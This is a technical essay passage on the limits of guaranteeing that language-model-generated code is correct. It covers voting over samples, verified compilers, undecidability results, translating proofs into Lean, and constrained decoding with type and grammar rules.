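*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is the clearest counterexample to the idea that collapse is inevitable. Its system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. With e = 0.0001 per move, the formula gives a less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance of success. The system sampled several answers for each move and chose between them by vote. Voting removes errors that differ from sample to sample, but not errors that most samples share. If a model usually misreads "remove the duplicates" in the same way, voting will select that misreading.

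So the compounding argument describes a model that writes from beginning to end without checking its work, and it doesn't show that models can't write long, correct programs. But refuting it doesn't produce a guarantee, because even with a very low error rate, a particular program can still be wrong.

### No step consults a specification

A better argument does not depend on an error rate. The model computes scores for possible next tokens, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the software discards some tokens, picks one, appends it and repeats the procedure. A guarantee would have to establish that every program this procedure emits belongs to Sat(s), the set of programs that meet the formal specification s. None of the steps tests for membership in Sat(s), so the fact that the procedure emitted a program does not imply that the program meets s.

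Training determines the scores, but it does not fill this gap. The first stage adjusts the model so that existing text becomes more probable. Existing code includes bugs, and much code that is correct for a slightly different purpose, such as loops in which n is the number of items and loops in which it is the last position. In later stages, developers reward outputs that meet some standard, such as being preferred by people or passing tests. This has made models far better at programming, but a higher average score on the training problems does not prove that the code for the next request will be correct. Even if a sound verifier had decided every reward, it would have checked only the programs written during training, not the one the user is about to run.

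Having the model reason first often helps, but it doesn't guarantee correct code either. Before it writes the loop, a model may work out in words that n is the last position and that `<=` is therefore correct. But the model produces this reasoning by the same sampling procedure as the code, so the reasoning can contain a mistake, and the code may not follow from it. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how well two reasoning models' answers agreed with their preceding reasoning, and found large differences between tasks and between models.

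### What a compiler has that a language model lacks

A Trail of Bits essay distinguishes language models from compilers, which it says are deterministic and preserve the meaning of the program. The essay is responding to a comparison that came up repeatedly at a conference for AI engineers. Forty years ago, programmers objected that high-level languages like C gave them less control than assembly, the notation closest to machine instructions, and some developers think the same worry about language models will also pass.

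A compiler is correct if it preserves the program's meaning, whether or not it is deterministic. The C language leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and a compiler may pick any of them. A deterministic compiler can still produce wrong code. The manual for CompCert, a C compiler developed by Leroy and others, cites researchers who spent two and a half years testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested at that time could silently produce wrong code from valid input.

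CompCert, by contrast, comes with a proof that if the source program never goes wrong, the compiled code does nothing that the source program could not have done. Its developers checked the proof with Rocq, but it does not cover running time or memory use.

The compiler translates a program in 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof, which must cover every possible program. This is feasible because large programs are made of smaller parts. To prove that a pass translates a + b correctly, one can assume that it translates a and b correctly and check only the addition. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, the whole compiler does too. The same researchers tested a 2011 version of CompCert with their random programs for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code.

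Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states what programmers gain from this. For every formal specification Spec,

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Whatever anyone has proved about the source program also holds for the compiled code.

CompCert's developers could prove that compilation preserves a C program's allowed behaviors only because they had first defined those behaviors mathematically. The proof doesn't cover the preprocessor, which pastes files together and expands abbreviations before compilation. According to the manual, this stage has no mathematical specification, so it is impossible even to state a theorem about its correctness. A plain-language request has the same problem, since the set U of programs the person would accept has no mathematical definition either.

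A formal input is necessary for a guarantee, but it isn't enough. A C function has a precise meaning, so one can state exactly what a correct translation into another language would be, but a model that translates it provides no proof that its output is correct. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of work that combines language models with compilers, warns that models can introduce subtle bugs, whereas a compiler has to guarantee equivalence. It describes formal verification of all such translations as resource-intensive and unsolved. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language designed to provide both the formal input and the proof. The programmer writes an unambiguous specification, a model inside the compiler writes the implementation, and the Dafny verifier has to accept it before compilation continues. The assurance comes from the verifier, so using a worse model would not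 weaken it.

### Is autoregression to blame?

A drawback of autoregressive generation, which writes one token at a time and conditions each on the text so far, is that the model has to commit to the beginning before it has written the end. Suppose we ask for two large random primes and their product. If the model writes the primes first, it only has to multiply them, but if it has to write the product first, it must then factor that number, which is thought to be infeasible for large numbers. A model that can make private notes avoids this by choosing the primes there. Code has milder versions of the same problem, since a loop condition often comes before the loop body it has to fit.

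Diffusion language models start from a text in which all the tokens are hidden or random, and fill in many positions over several rounds. Some can change a token after the rest of the program has appeared, so they could turn `<` into `<=`. But they still choose tokens according to learned probabilities, and they stop when the rounds are over, whether or not the program meets a specification. LeCun has long favored energy-based models, which score a whole text at once. That score is also learned, so a wrong program can get a good one. Miranda suggests that if errors turn out to be recoverable, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, not between autoregressive and energy-based models.

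Human programmers lack this check too, even though they don't write strictly from left to right, usually know what the program is for, and can ask questions. Random testing found more than 325 bugs in compilers written by specialists working from a detailed language standard. When programmers need more assurance than care can provide, they test the finished program or prove something about it, and they can do the same with a model's code. Changing the order in which a model writes code may make it better at programming, but it doesn't add the check.

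### Proving something about the network

One could also try to prove directly that a trained neural network writes only correct programs, since the network is a mathematical function with fixed numbers in it. Researchers do prove properties of neural networks, and they compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the task as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and classified images. Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for image-classifying transformers used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current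 standards, is more than 100,000 times as large as those networks.

The properties are also modest. For those small transformers, the tools try to prove that the label of a particular image stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255. Such a proof covers only inputs close to that image, while a guarantee about a code generator would have to cover every request anyone might type.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A sound verifier that can only observe the model's answers must, in the worst case, try every one. A verifier that can inspect the network's parameters might do better, but it has no general shortcut either. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether any input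 makes a transformer encoder, a close relative of the networks in language models, give a certain kind of answer. No algorithm can always decide this for the idealized encoders that theorists usually study. For encoders with limited-precision arithmetic, the problem is decidable, but in some cases so hard that no method can be fast on every network.

More can be proved about a single prompt. The *BEAVER* verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues computes bounds on the probability that a model's response has some property, such as containing no insecure code. It starts with the bounds 0 and 1 and explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished text. Each complete response that has the property raises the lower bound by its probability, and each one that lacks it reduces the upper bound by its probability. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops. The method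 worked for models with up to 70 billion parameters, much larger than those in the competition, because it runs the network and reads the output probabilities without analyzing the internal computation. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a sample, which gives a statistical result rather than a proof for every prompt.

The method also needs a program that can decide whether a given complete response has the property. For functional correctness, that program would have to test code against a formal specification. Anyone who had such a program could apply it to the code they are about to run, without knowing anything about the other programs the model might have written.

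## Does the theory of computation rule a guarantee out?

No program can decide, for every piece of code and every formal specification, whether the code meets the specification. Mathematicians proved this long before language models existed. The proofs alone do not establish that nobody can guarantee what a model writes, although some recent papers draw that conclusion from them.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

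The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will stop on that input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gets this right in every case. His version of the problem was to determine whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe as equivalent.

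To prove this, suppose someone has written a function halts(p, x) that always gives the right answer. We can use it to write a program g, which takes the text of a program p and calls halts(p, p). If the answer is yes, g loops forever, and if the answer is no, g stops. When we run g on its own text, it therefore runs forever if halts(g, g) returns yes and stops if it returns no. Either answer is wrong, so the function cannot exist.

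Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property for all programs.

Meeting the duplicates specification is one of these properties. Suppose we had a perfect checker for it and wanted to know whether some program *a* stops on input *i*. We could write a new program that runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then correctly removes the duplicates from its own input list. If *a* stops, the new program is correct. If *a* runs forever, so does the new program, and it fails the requirement to end. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem. If the specification covers only runs that end, we make the new program return [1, 1] instead of removing the duplicates, which is always wrong because the output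 contains a duplicate. The new program is then partially correct exactly when *a* never stops.

Even for programs that always end, no general procedure can decide whether they are correct. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list correctly unless the first nine numbers solve a certain polynomial equation, in which case it returns [1, 1]. This program always ends, and it is correct on every list exactly when the equation has no solution in natural numbers. Deciding whether such equations have solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no procedure can do it for all of them. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) uses this approach to prove Rice's theorem without any program that refers to itself, and includes a version checked in Rocq.

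So a verifier that always reaches a verdict on programs in a general-purpose language can't be both sound and complete. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) concludes that no prover can be fully automatic for all programs and that users will have to help, for example by supplying loop invariants (statements that are true before and after every pass of a loop).

Strictly speaking, these theorems are about machines with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could check them all. But real computers have billions of bits, and Kang and Kim conclude that checking all their states is no different in practice from checking infinitely many.

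### Judging programs and writing them

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, apply the halting problem to language models. Their Theorem 3 covers any computable function h that takes a program and an input and answers "halts" or "does not halt". They prove that h is wrong for infinitely many program-input pairs. If h were wrong for only finitely many, we could list the right answers for those pairs in a table. A program that checked the table first and used h for every other pair would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

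The proof is correct and holds for any model, however large or well trained. Mohsin and colleagues add that users naturally ask models questions of this kind, such as whether a loop will terminate.

One objection is that infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suzuki and He (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, even though infinitely many inputs still cause errors. That is reassuring for everyday use, but a low probability of error does not guarantee that any particular output is correct.

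A better objection is that Theorem 3 describes a different task. The function h must return yes or no for every possible program. A model that writes code only has to deal with the program it writes, and it can write one whose correctness is easy to prove. It may also decline a request, whereas h has no third output.

The same distinction applies to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which concludes from Rice's theorem that the guarantees of automated code review "can never be total". That is true of a reviewer that must correctly judge any code submitted, but a team can instead reject every submission that comes without a proof.

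### Programs that come with proofs

A search for a proof may never end, but checking a proposed proof always does, because the proof is a finite text. Kang and Kim examine what happens when a statistical generator proposes candidates and a checker that always finishes tests them. They apply their result to attacks on software and to mathematical proofs, but it covers any candidate that a program can check, including a program paired with a proof that it meets a given specification.

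As with Leroy's validator, every accepted program is then correct, however poor the generator. Undecidability affects only the cases where no program is accepted. If the generator stops after some number of attempts, it will give up on infinitely many problems that have a solution. If it keeps going until a program is accepted, and eventually tries every candidate, it will find a solution whenever there is one but run forever when there is none. A better model finds more solutions within a given number of attempts, but no model removes this limit.

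Councilman and colleagues propose the same procedure for code. They assume that a machine can decide whether a program meets a specification, which Rice's theorem rules out, at least for general-purpose languages. But the procedure needs only a sound verifier.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI systems as a whole. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system always meets a given standard, but combining parts and operations that have been proved to meet it can produce infinitely many systems that do too. The paper therefore recommends building the guarantee in from the beginning.

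This approach leaves out many correct programs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if no procedure can list all the permitted outputs, then any generator that emits only permitted ones misses infinitely many of them. No procedure can list all the programs that meet the duplicates specification, so the result applies to them. But the user needs only one such program. Suppose the polynomial equation in the earlier example has no solution, but nobody can prove it. The program in that example is then correct but has no known proof. If we delete its test for the equation, we get a program that behaves identically and is easy to prove correct.

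*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that even a model combined with a verifier remains incomplete, because a sufficiently expressive system of this kind can represent some outputs that it can neither generate nor verify. This is compatible with a guarantee, which requires soundness but not completeness. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the important question for models that may answer "I do not know" is how many inputs they can still answer correctly. We can't tell from the undecidability theorems how many ordinary programming requests such a model could answer correctly.

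Sometimes a system can check the results instead of the program. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output and substitutes a harmless default for any that fails the check. For the duplicates program, the filter would compare each returned list with the input and report an error if either condition fails. No wrong list would reach the user, even if nobody had proved anything about the program. The filter needs a time limit, because it can't check the output of a program that never stops. It doesn't help if the user needs a result every time.

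### When there is no program or no proof

Some specifications describe exactly one right answer for every input, but no program can produce all of those answers. One example is "Return true if the given program stops on the given input, and false otherwise." This sounds useful and, unlike the request about the two locks, isn't contradictory. But a system that delivers only programs proved to meet their specifications will never deliver one for this specification. The user would have to accept a weaker specification, such as one that allows the program to answer "don't know".

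For other specifications, a correct program exists but can't be proved correct in a given proof system. One example is a specification for a program that prints 1 if a particular polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers and 0 if it has none. Either "print 1" or "print 0" must be correct. If the equation has a solution, exhibiting it proves that "print 1" is correct. But for any consistent proof system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic, there are equations that have no solution, even though the system can't prove that they have none. For such an equation, "print 0" is correct, but the system can't prove it. A more complicated program wouldn't help, because a proof that it was correct, together with a record of it printing 0, would prove that the equation has no solution.

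A stronger proof system may settle that equation, but it will have unprovable truths of its own. Few programmers are likely to encounter this problem, because the correctness of ordinary software rarely depends on such truths.

Endless searches are a more practical concern. After a thousand failed attempts, the specification may be impossible to meet, the proof system may be too weak, or the model may be one attempt away from success. Kang and Kim point out that the failures look the same in each case, so there is no general rule for when to give up. Developers have to set a limit on the search, and a system that reaches it should report that it found no solution without claiming that none exists.

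### A number that may not exist

Everything so far has started from a formal specification, but someone or something first has to translate the request into one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the theory of computation limits this translation much more severely.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean version and found places where the two differ. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but the code doesn't show that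 the written argument is correct.

In a simpler example of this, they gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid proof based on the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This defeats the purpose for someone who wants to know whether the original proof is right. It matters less for code, because the user will run the repaired program, not the faulty draft, but the specification must not change.

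Their main theorem is about translating statements. Imagine a textbook whose author lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The author picks one, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is true of every number, but r may not be a number at all. If p is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but not for n = 1, so N = 1 and r = 1/2. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so no N exists and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator has to refuse in the second case, so it must be able to tell the two cases apart.

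This is harder than the halting problem. With a magic device that solved the halting problem, we could find out for any particular n whether a search for solutions would ever stop, and so whether the equation has one. We could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If N exists, we will reach it, but if every n has a solution, we will go on forever without finding out. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, even with the device, no method works for all polynomials when k is at least 9. For every computer program, there is a polynomial p whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input, and logicians already knew that no procedure can decide this for every program, even with the device. Checking total correctness involves a question of the same difficulty, because it requires knowing whether a program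 stops on every input.

Bastounis and colleagues then build definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for every", and show that each added alternation makes the question harder. There is no highest level of difficulty, so they describe faithful translation as harder than any computational problem.

Having a model try translations until Lean accepts one would not avoid the difficulty, because Lean can accept a translation that doesn't match the text. Lean's mathematical library has a function, sInf, that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If a translation uses sInf to define N, then for x₁ + x₂ − n Lean sets N to 0 and r to 1. The remark becomes (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, and Lean accepts the proof, although the number in the textbook does not exist. Similarly, if the specification for an ordinary request used sInf to define "the first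 day with no sales", numbering the days from 0, the result for a year with sales every day would be January 1.

Bastounis and colleagues go too far in concluding that guessing and checking is "doomed to mistranslate", because the system could also require a proof that N exists before it accepts a translation. It would then never accept an undefined N, though it might search forever. A translator could also include the assumption that N exists in the statement, by writing "there is a smallest n without a solution, and the equation holds for the resulting r". This can be written in Lean whether or not N exists, but it has a proof only if N does. It is debatable whether this is a faithful translation, since the textbook assumes that N exists rather than asserting it, but the translator can write it without solving an undecidable problem.

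The theorem covers a translator that must handle every polynomial in an infinite list and must always either produce a faithful translation or report that none is possible. It doesn't identify any particular definition that such a translator can't handle, and one line of algebra settled both examples above. It also doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I don't know" or ask the author whether N exists. Most software requests don't define anything by whether a polynomial equation has no solutions, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that translating them is impossible.

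Another of their examples is closer to everyday failures. Someone asks a model to state in Lean that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the model instead writes that there are infinitely many primes. Lean accepts this because the statement is well formed and has a proof. Nothing undecidable is involved, and anyone who compares the two sentences can see the mistake. But Lean can't detect it, because it receives only the translation.

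## Can the model be restricted to correct programs while it writes?

Ordinary text generation never tests code against a specification, but the software that picks each token can block any token that would break a stated rule. This is called constrained decoding. The rule can be as simple as "brackets must match", but to guarantee functional correctness it would have to be "the finished program meets the formal specification".

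### The test at each step

Let L be the set of programs that obey the rule. A half-written program is usually not in L, so the software has to test whether the text so far can still grow into a member of L. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define the set of texts that pass this test as

Lᵖ = {s | there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}

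Generation starts from a text in Lᵖ, such as the empty text, and repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for each token that could follow the current text s.
2. The software samples a token t.
3. If t is the token that ends the text, the software stops, provided s is in L. If t is any other token, the software appends it, provided the longer text is in Lᵖ.
4. If t fails its test, the software sets the probability of t to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and samples again.

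The result is a sample from the allowed tokens alone. If C(s) is the set of tokens allowed after s, *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the new probability of an allowed token t as

P_con(t | s) = P(t | s) / Σ P(u | s), summed over all u in C(s)

Suppose the text so far is `(a + b`, and the model gives a 60 percent probability to ending there, 30 percent to `)` and 10 percent to `*`. The text can't end while the bracket is open, so `)` rises to 75 percent and `*` to 25 percent.

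Every finished program obeys the rule, regardless of the model's quality, because the software stops only when the text is in L. The software also never runs out of allowed tokens. The text starts in Lᵖ, and the software appends a token only if the longer text is also in Lᵖ, so the text always stays in Lᵖ. Any text in Lᵖ is either complete or has a next character that keeps it in Lᵖ, and the vocabularies of language models include all common single characters.

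But the argument doesn't prove that the procedure ever stops. A model can keep adding terms to a sum or lines to a comment, and each addition passes the test. Real systems therefore limit time or tokens. If generation reaches the limit, the user gets an unfinished program with no guarantee.

An ordinary compiler can't perform the prefix test, because it judges complete programs. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `1 + myString`. A strict type checker would reject this as a finished expression, but the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`. Most research on constrained decoding is about building prefix tests for particular rules.

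The guarantee comes from the test of the finished text, not from the prefix test. Nagy and colleagues prove that if the test of the finished text is sound, every output obeys the rule, even if the prefix test lets through texts that have no valid completion. Software that generated whole programs and discarded those that broke the rule would give the same guarantee, but the prefix test sometimes saves a great deal of work. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, consider a model that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a rule that accepts only a row of D zeros. Generating whole texts until one is right takes an average of 2^D × D tokens, while generating with an exact prefix test takes an average of 2D. For D = 20, that is about 21 million tokens compared with 40.

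### Grammars and types

The simplest useful rule is a grammar, which defines which texts are well formed in a programming language. For context-free grammars, the usual kind, software can decide exactly whether a prefix has a valid completion. This is harder for diffusion models because their unfinished texts have gaps in the middle, but *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) reports that they reach almost 100 percent syntactic correctness in nearly all its experiments.

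Grammars exclude few of the mistakes that models make. Mündler and colleagues had six open-weight models write TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. Syntax errors made up 6 percent of the compilation errors, and the rest were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects a string. A grammar can also accept text that isn't meant as code. In the small language that Nagy and colleagues used for some of their tests, words in a row count as function calls, so a model could write an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" and still satisfy the grammar constraint.

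To enforce types, the software has to look ahead. In one example from Mündler and colleagues, a program has stored a number in `num` and continues with `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects a string, so the model must not close the bracket yet, but it could still write `.toString()` to turn the number into a string. The software checks for such continuations by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that produce one type from another. Determining whether anything can produce a value of the required type is a classic problem in logic called type inhabitation.

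The search could go on forever in some cases, so it skips very complicated types. It is still sound (every prefix it accepts has a well-typed completion), but it may reject some valid programs. Nagy and colleagues made the opposite choice in their type checker for part of TypeScript. It never rejects a prefix that has a well-typed completion, but it accepts some prefixes that have none and relies on the final test to catch them. They note that no checker for this problem can avoid both faults.

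When models wrote new functions or translated them from Python, the type constraints of Mündler and colleagues reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 75.3 percent on HumanEval and 52.1 percent on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. A perfect grammar constraint would have reduced that number by only 9.0 and 4.9 percent. Some programs still failed to compile, partly because the software cut off any that took more than 300 seconds. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent, because many of the programs that now compiled were still wrong.

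### Rules about running code

A program with correct types can still crash or run forever. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) needed to prevent both, because their model writes new abilities for video game characters during play. They designed sLua, a restricted version of the scripting language Lua that adds declared types. The scripts act on the game through 55 functions, and the prefix test rejects any call that doesn't match one of them. Li and colleagues prove that every script the system finishes writing will stop running eventually and will cause no errors in the game engine.

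The proof works only because the language leaves so much out. It has no recursive functions, no null pointers and no data structures that grow, and it limits how often a loop can repeat. Because no program in the language can run forever, the halting problem is not an obstacle.

The theorem doesn't cover whether a script matches its description. To measure that, Li and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 80 sets of scripts from each method. Their system, which used the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, produced a working set more often than any unconstrained model. But unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given a chance to correct its errors, had 38 sets in the top range of scores, compared with 33 for the constrained system. The constrained system failed only when the model repeated itself until it reached the 1,500-token limit.

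Nagy and colleagues built a tool that lets users program their own rules. The user supplies a grammar and one or more functions, called pruners, that remove rule-breaking programs from a set. A prefix usually has infinitely many completions, but the tool can store them in a finite structure that refers back to itself, just as a sum can be defined as "a number, or a sum plus a number". The tool applies the pruners to this structure and checks whether any program is left. Suppose the rule is "a sum of odd numbers with an even total" and the text so far is `1+2`. The tool forbids `+`, because that would make 2 one of the numbers, but it allows another `2`, because the model could then write `1+221`.

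Nagy and colleagues also used the tool to require that the output be equivalent to a program the user supplies, which comes close to requiring functional correctness. They gave models ten short arithmetic programs to rewrite, and accepted any version that a fixed list of algebraic rules could derive from the original. In 50 attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B produced no correct rewrites without constraints, one with a grammar, and 45 with the equivalence constraint. In another case, CodeLlama-7B had to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale`. Under the grammar alone, it left out the first `start` and stopped. The equivalence constraint would have forced it to continue and add `+ start`. The overhead was typically between 50 and 230 milliseconds per token, for models that need around 80 milliseconds to produce one.

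This works because the language has no loops and because someone has already written a correct program. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) handles rules that depend on the values of variables. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that there are none, to stop models from writing C code that could divide by zero, use a variable before it has a value, or read memory through a null pointer, which points to nothing. In one example, a function begins with `assert(arr)`, which halts the program if the pointer to the array is null. With that line deleted, the system rejected the bracket in `arr[` further down because the pointer might be null.

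A solver doesn't always reach an answer in time. When it doesn't, the system can reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but loses valid programs, or accept it and rely on a later check of the longer text. Maghera and colleagues tested the second option on 77 tasks with a limit of five seconds per query. Between 21.7 and 25.4 percent of the queries ran out of time, depending on the temperature. A program written this way has a guarantee only if a later check covers all of it. If that check fails, any of the unchecked tokens may have caused the failure, and the tested system could not go back and replace them.

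### Which wrong programs survive

The table below shows what each kind of rule would do with the request "remove the duplicates from a list". The example is hypothetical, because sLua has no lists of varying length and the equivalence rules of Nagy and colleagues don't cover loops.

| Rule enforced during writing | A wrong program it excludes | A wrong program it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | One with a missing bracket | One that returns the length of the list |
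| Types | One that returns the length of the list | One that loops forever |
| Types and limits on loops | One that loops forever | One that returns its input unchanged |
| Solver-backed rules for C | One that reads the list through a null pointer | One that reads past the end of the list |
| Equivalence to a given program | One that returns its input unchanged | One that repeats a mistake in the given program |

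A function whose whole body is `return a;` satisfies the first three rules in the table, and so does one that always returns an empty list. A program that keeps the first copy of each value but never looks at the last element also satisfies them, though its error is harder to spot. It returns the right answer for [2, 3, 1, 3] because the last element is a duplicate, but it returns [1] for [1, 2]. The C rules allow a program to read past the end of the list because Maghera and colleagues left out a full model of memory, which would have made the solver slower.

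### Why not make the specification the rule?

To exclude all of these programs, the rule would have to be the formal specification itself. The prefix test would then have to determine whether any completion of the text meets the specification. This amounts to program synthesis, the problem of finding a program that meets a specification. Before the model has written anything, the test would have to determine whether any such program exists.

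Botta and colleagues point out that software with an exact prefix test could try every token at each position and keep one that passes. For texts of a fixed length, the number of tests is at most the length times the vocabulary size, and the result is certain to obey the rule. The model would only influence which of the correct programs the user gets.

Nagy and colleagues note that the prefix test can also be undecidable even when a machine can decide whether any finished program obeys the rule. Hilbert's tenth problem, from the previous section, provides an example. Suppose the rule is that the text must list natural numbers that solve a certain polynomial equation. Anyone can check a finished list by arithmetic, but no procedure can decide for every equation whether the empty text has a valid completion.

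Even a problem that a computer can always solve in principle may take too long to solve. Botta and colleagues give the example of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Checking an answer only requires adding the numbers, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An exact prefix test would make finding an answer easy, so the test itself must be just as hard.

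Botta and colleagues also prove a limit that comes from the model rather than the rule. They construct a model that writes D digits, each 0 or 1. The first D − 1 are random, and the last always makes the number of 1s odd, unless the earlier digits match a secret string. Getting a text with an even number of 1s from this model requires finding that string, which takes at least 2^(D−1) queries on average. The prefix test they define wouldn't help, although they present this as a case that is hard without one. The test would accept every shorter text, because each has a completion with an even number of 1s, but the model almost never writes the last digit needed. Real models are less extreme, but the needed token may still be very improbable.

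Even a perfect prefix test for functional correctness might not guide the model much, because almost any half-written program in a general-purpose language can still become correct. If a loop skips the last element, the model can handle that element after the loop, and if it has written `return a`, it can continue with `.filter(` to remove the duplicates. The test would not reject the program until the model typed the semicolon in `return a;`. Nagy and colleagues saw something similar with types. A model declared a variable constant and later needed to change it in a loop, which the rule forbade. The models typically could not recover from such conflicts, and at best went on writing blank space and comments.

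Livshits (2026) raises the same difficulty for security rules in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*. A half-written program that has not yet cleaned up text from an untrusted user may do so later, so nobody can tell yet whether it is insecure. Livshits still favors enforcing hard rules during generation over searching for flaws afterward, and suggests using diffusion models, which produce the whole program together so that all of it can be checked. That would avoid reasoning about missing code, but a verifier would still have to establish that the whole program is correct.

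### When restrictions make the code worse

Forbidding tokens also changes how likely the remaining programs are relative to each other. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three random binary digits and a rule that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. They are equally likely under the model, so each should appear a third of the time. But with the rule enforced, the first digit is still 1 half of the time, and the other two digits must then be 0. The text 100 therefore appears half of the time, and the other two a quarter each. In a similar example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a text that should have a probability of 1/17 gets 1/2. This happens because the prefix test only checks that at least one valid completion exists, not how many there are or how probable they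 are under the model.

The formula from *AdapTrack* implies a general expression for this effect. If mᵢ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step i, then a valid text s gets the probability

P_con(s) = P(s) / (m₁ × m₂ × … )

The boost is largest for texts that include steps where the model gave most of the probability to forbidden tokens. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.1 at each of three steps, the text becomes 1,000 times as likely as before. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) warns that this can steer a model toward beginnings that fit the rule easily instead of correct answers.

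The program obeys the rule, but it may be worse in ways the rule doesn't cover. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the type constraints of Mündler and colleagues on the same six models and found that the models usually solved more problems without them. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3 percent of the HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3 percent with them. Mündler and colleagues had found a small improvement, but they applied the constraints only to programs that had failed to compile, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied them to every program.

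Biagiola and colleagues blame the checker's incompleteness, meaning that it rejects some valid programs. TypeScript allows a program to call a function that it defines further down, but the checker does not. In one task, the unconstrained model called `isPalindrome` and defined it afterward. Under the constraint, the checker blocked that name, so after `is` the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, a forced choice like this made the model repeat itself until it ran out of time. Without constraints, the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them.

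To see what happens with a complete rule, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files whose grammar software can enforce fully. They then made the rule incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The figures are the percentage of files that exactly matched the expected answer:

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
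|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The space has no effect on what the file means, yet forbidding it almost destroyed the largest model's performance. Forbidding comments made no noticeable difference to any model, probably because the models had little need for them in these files.

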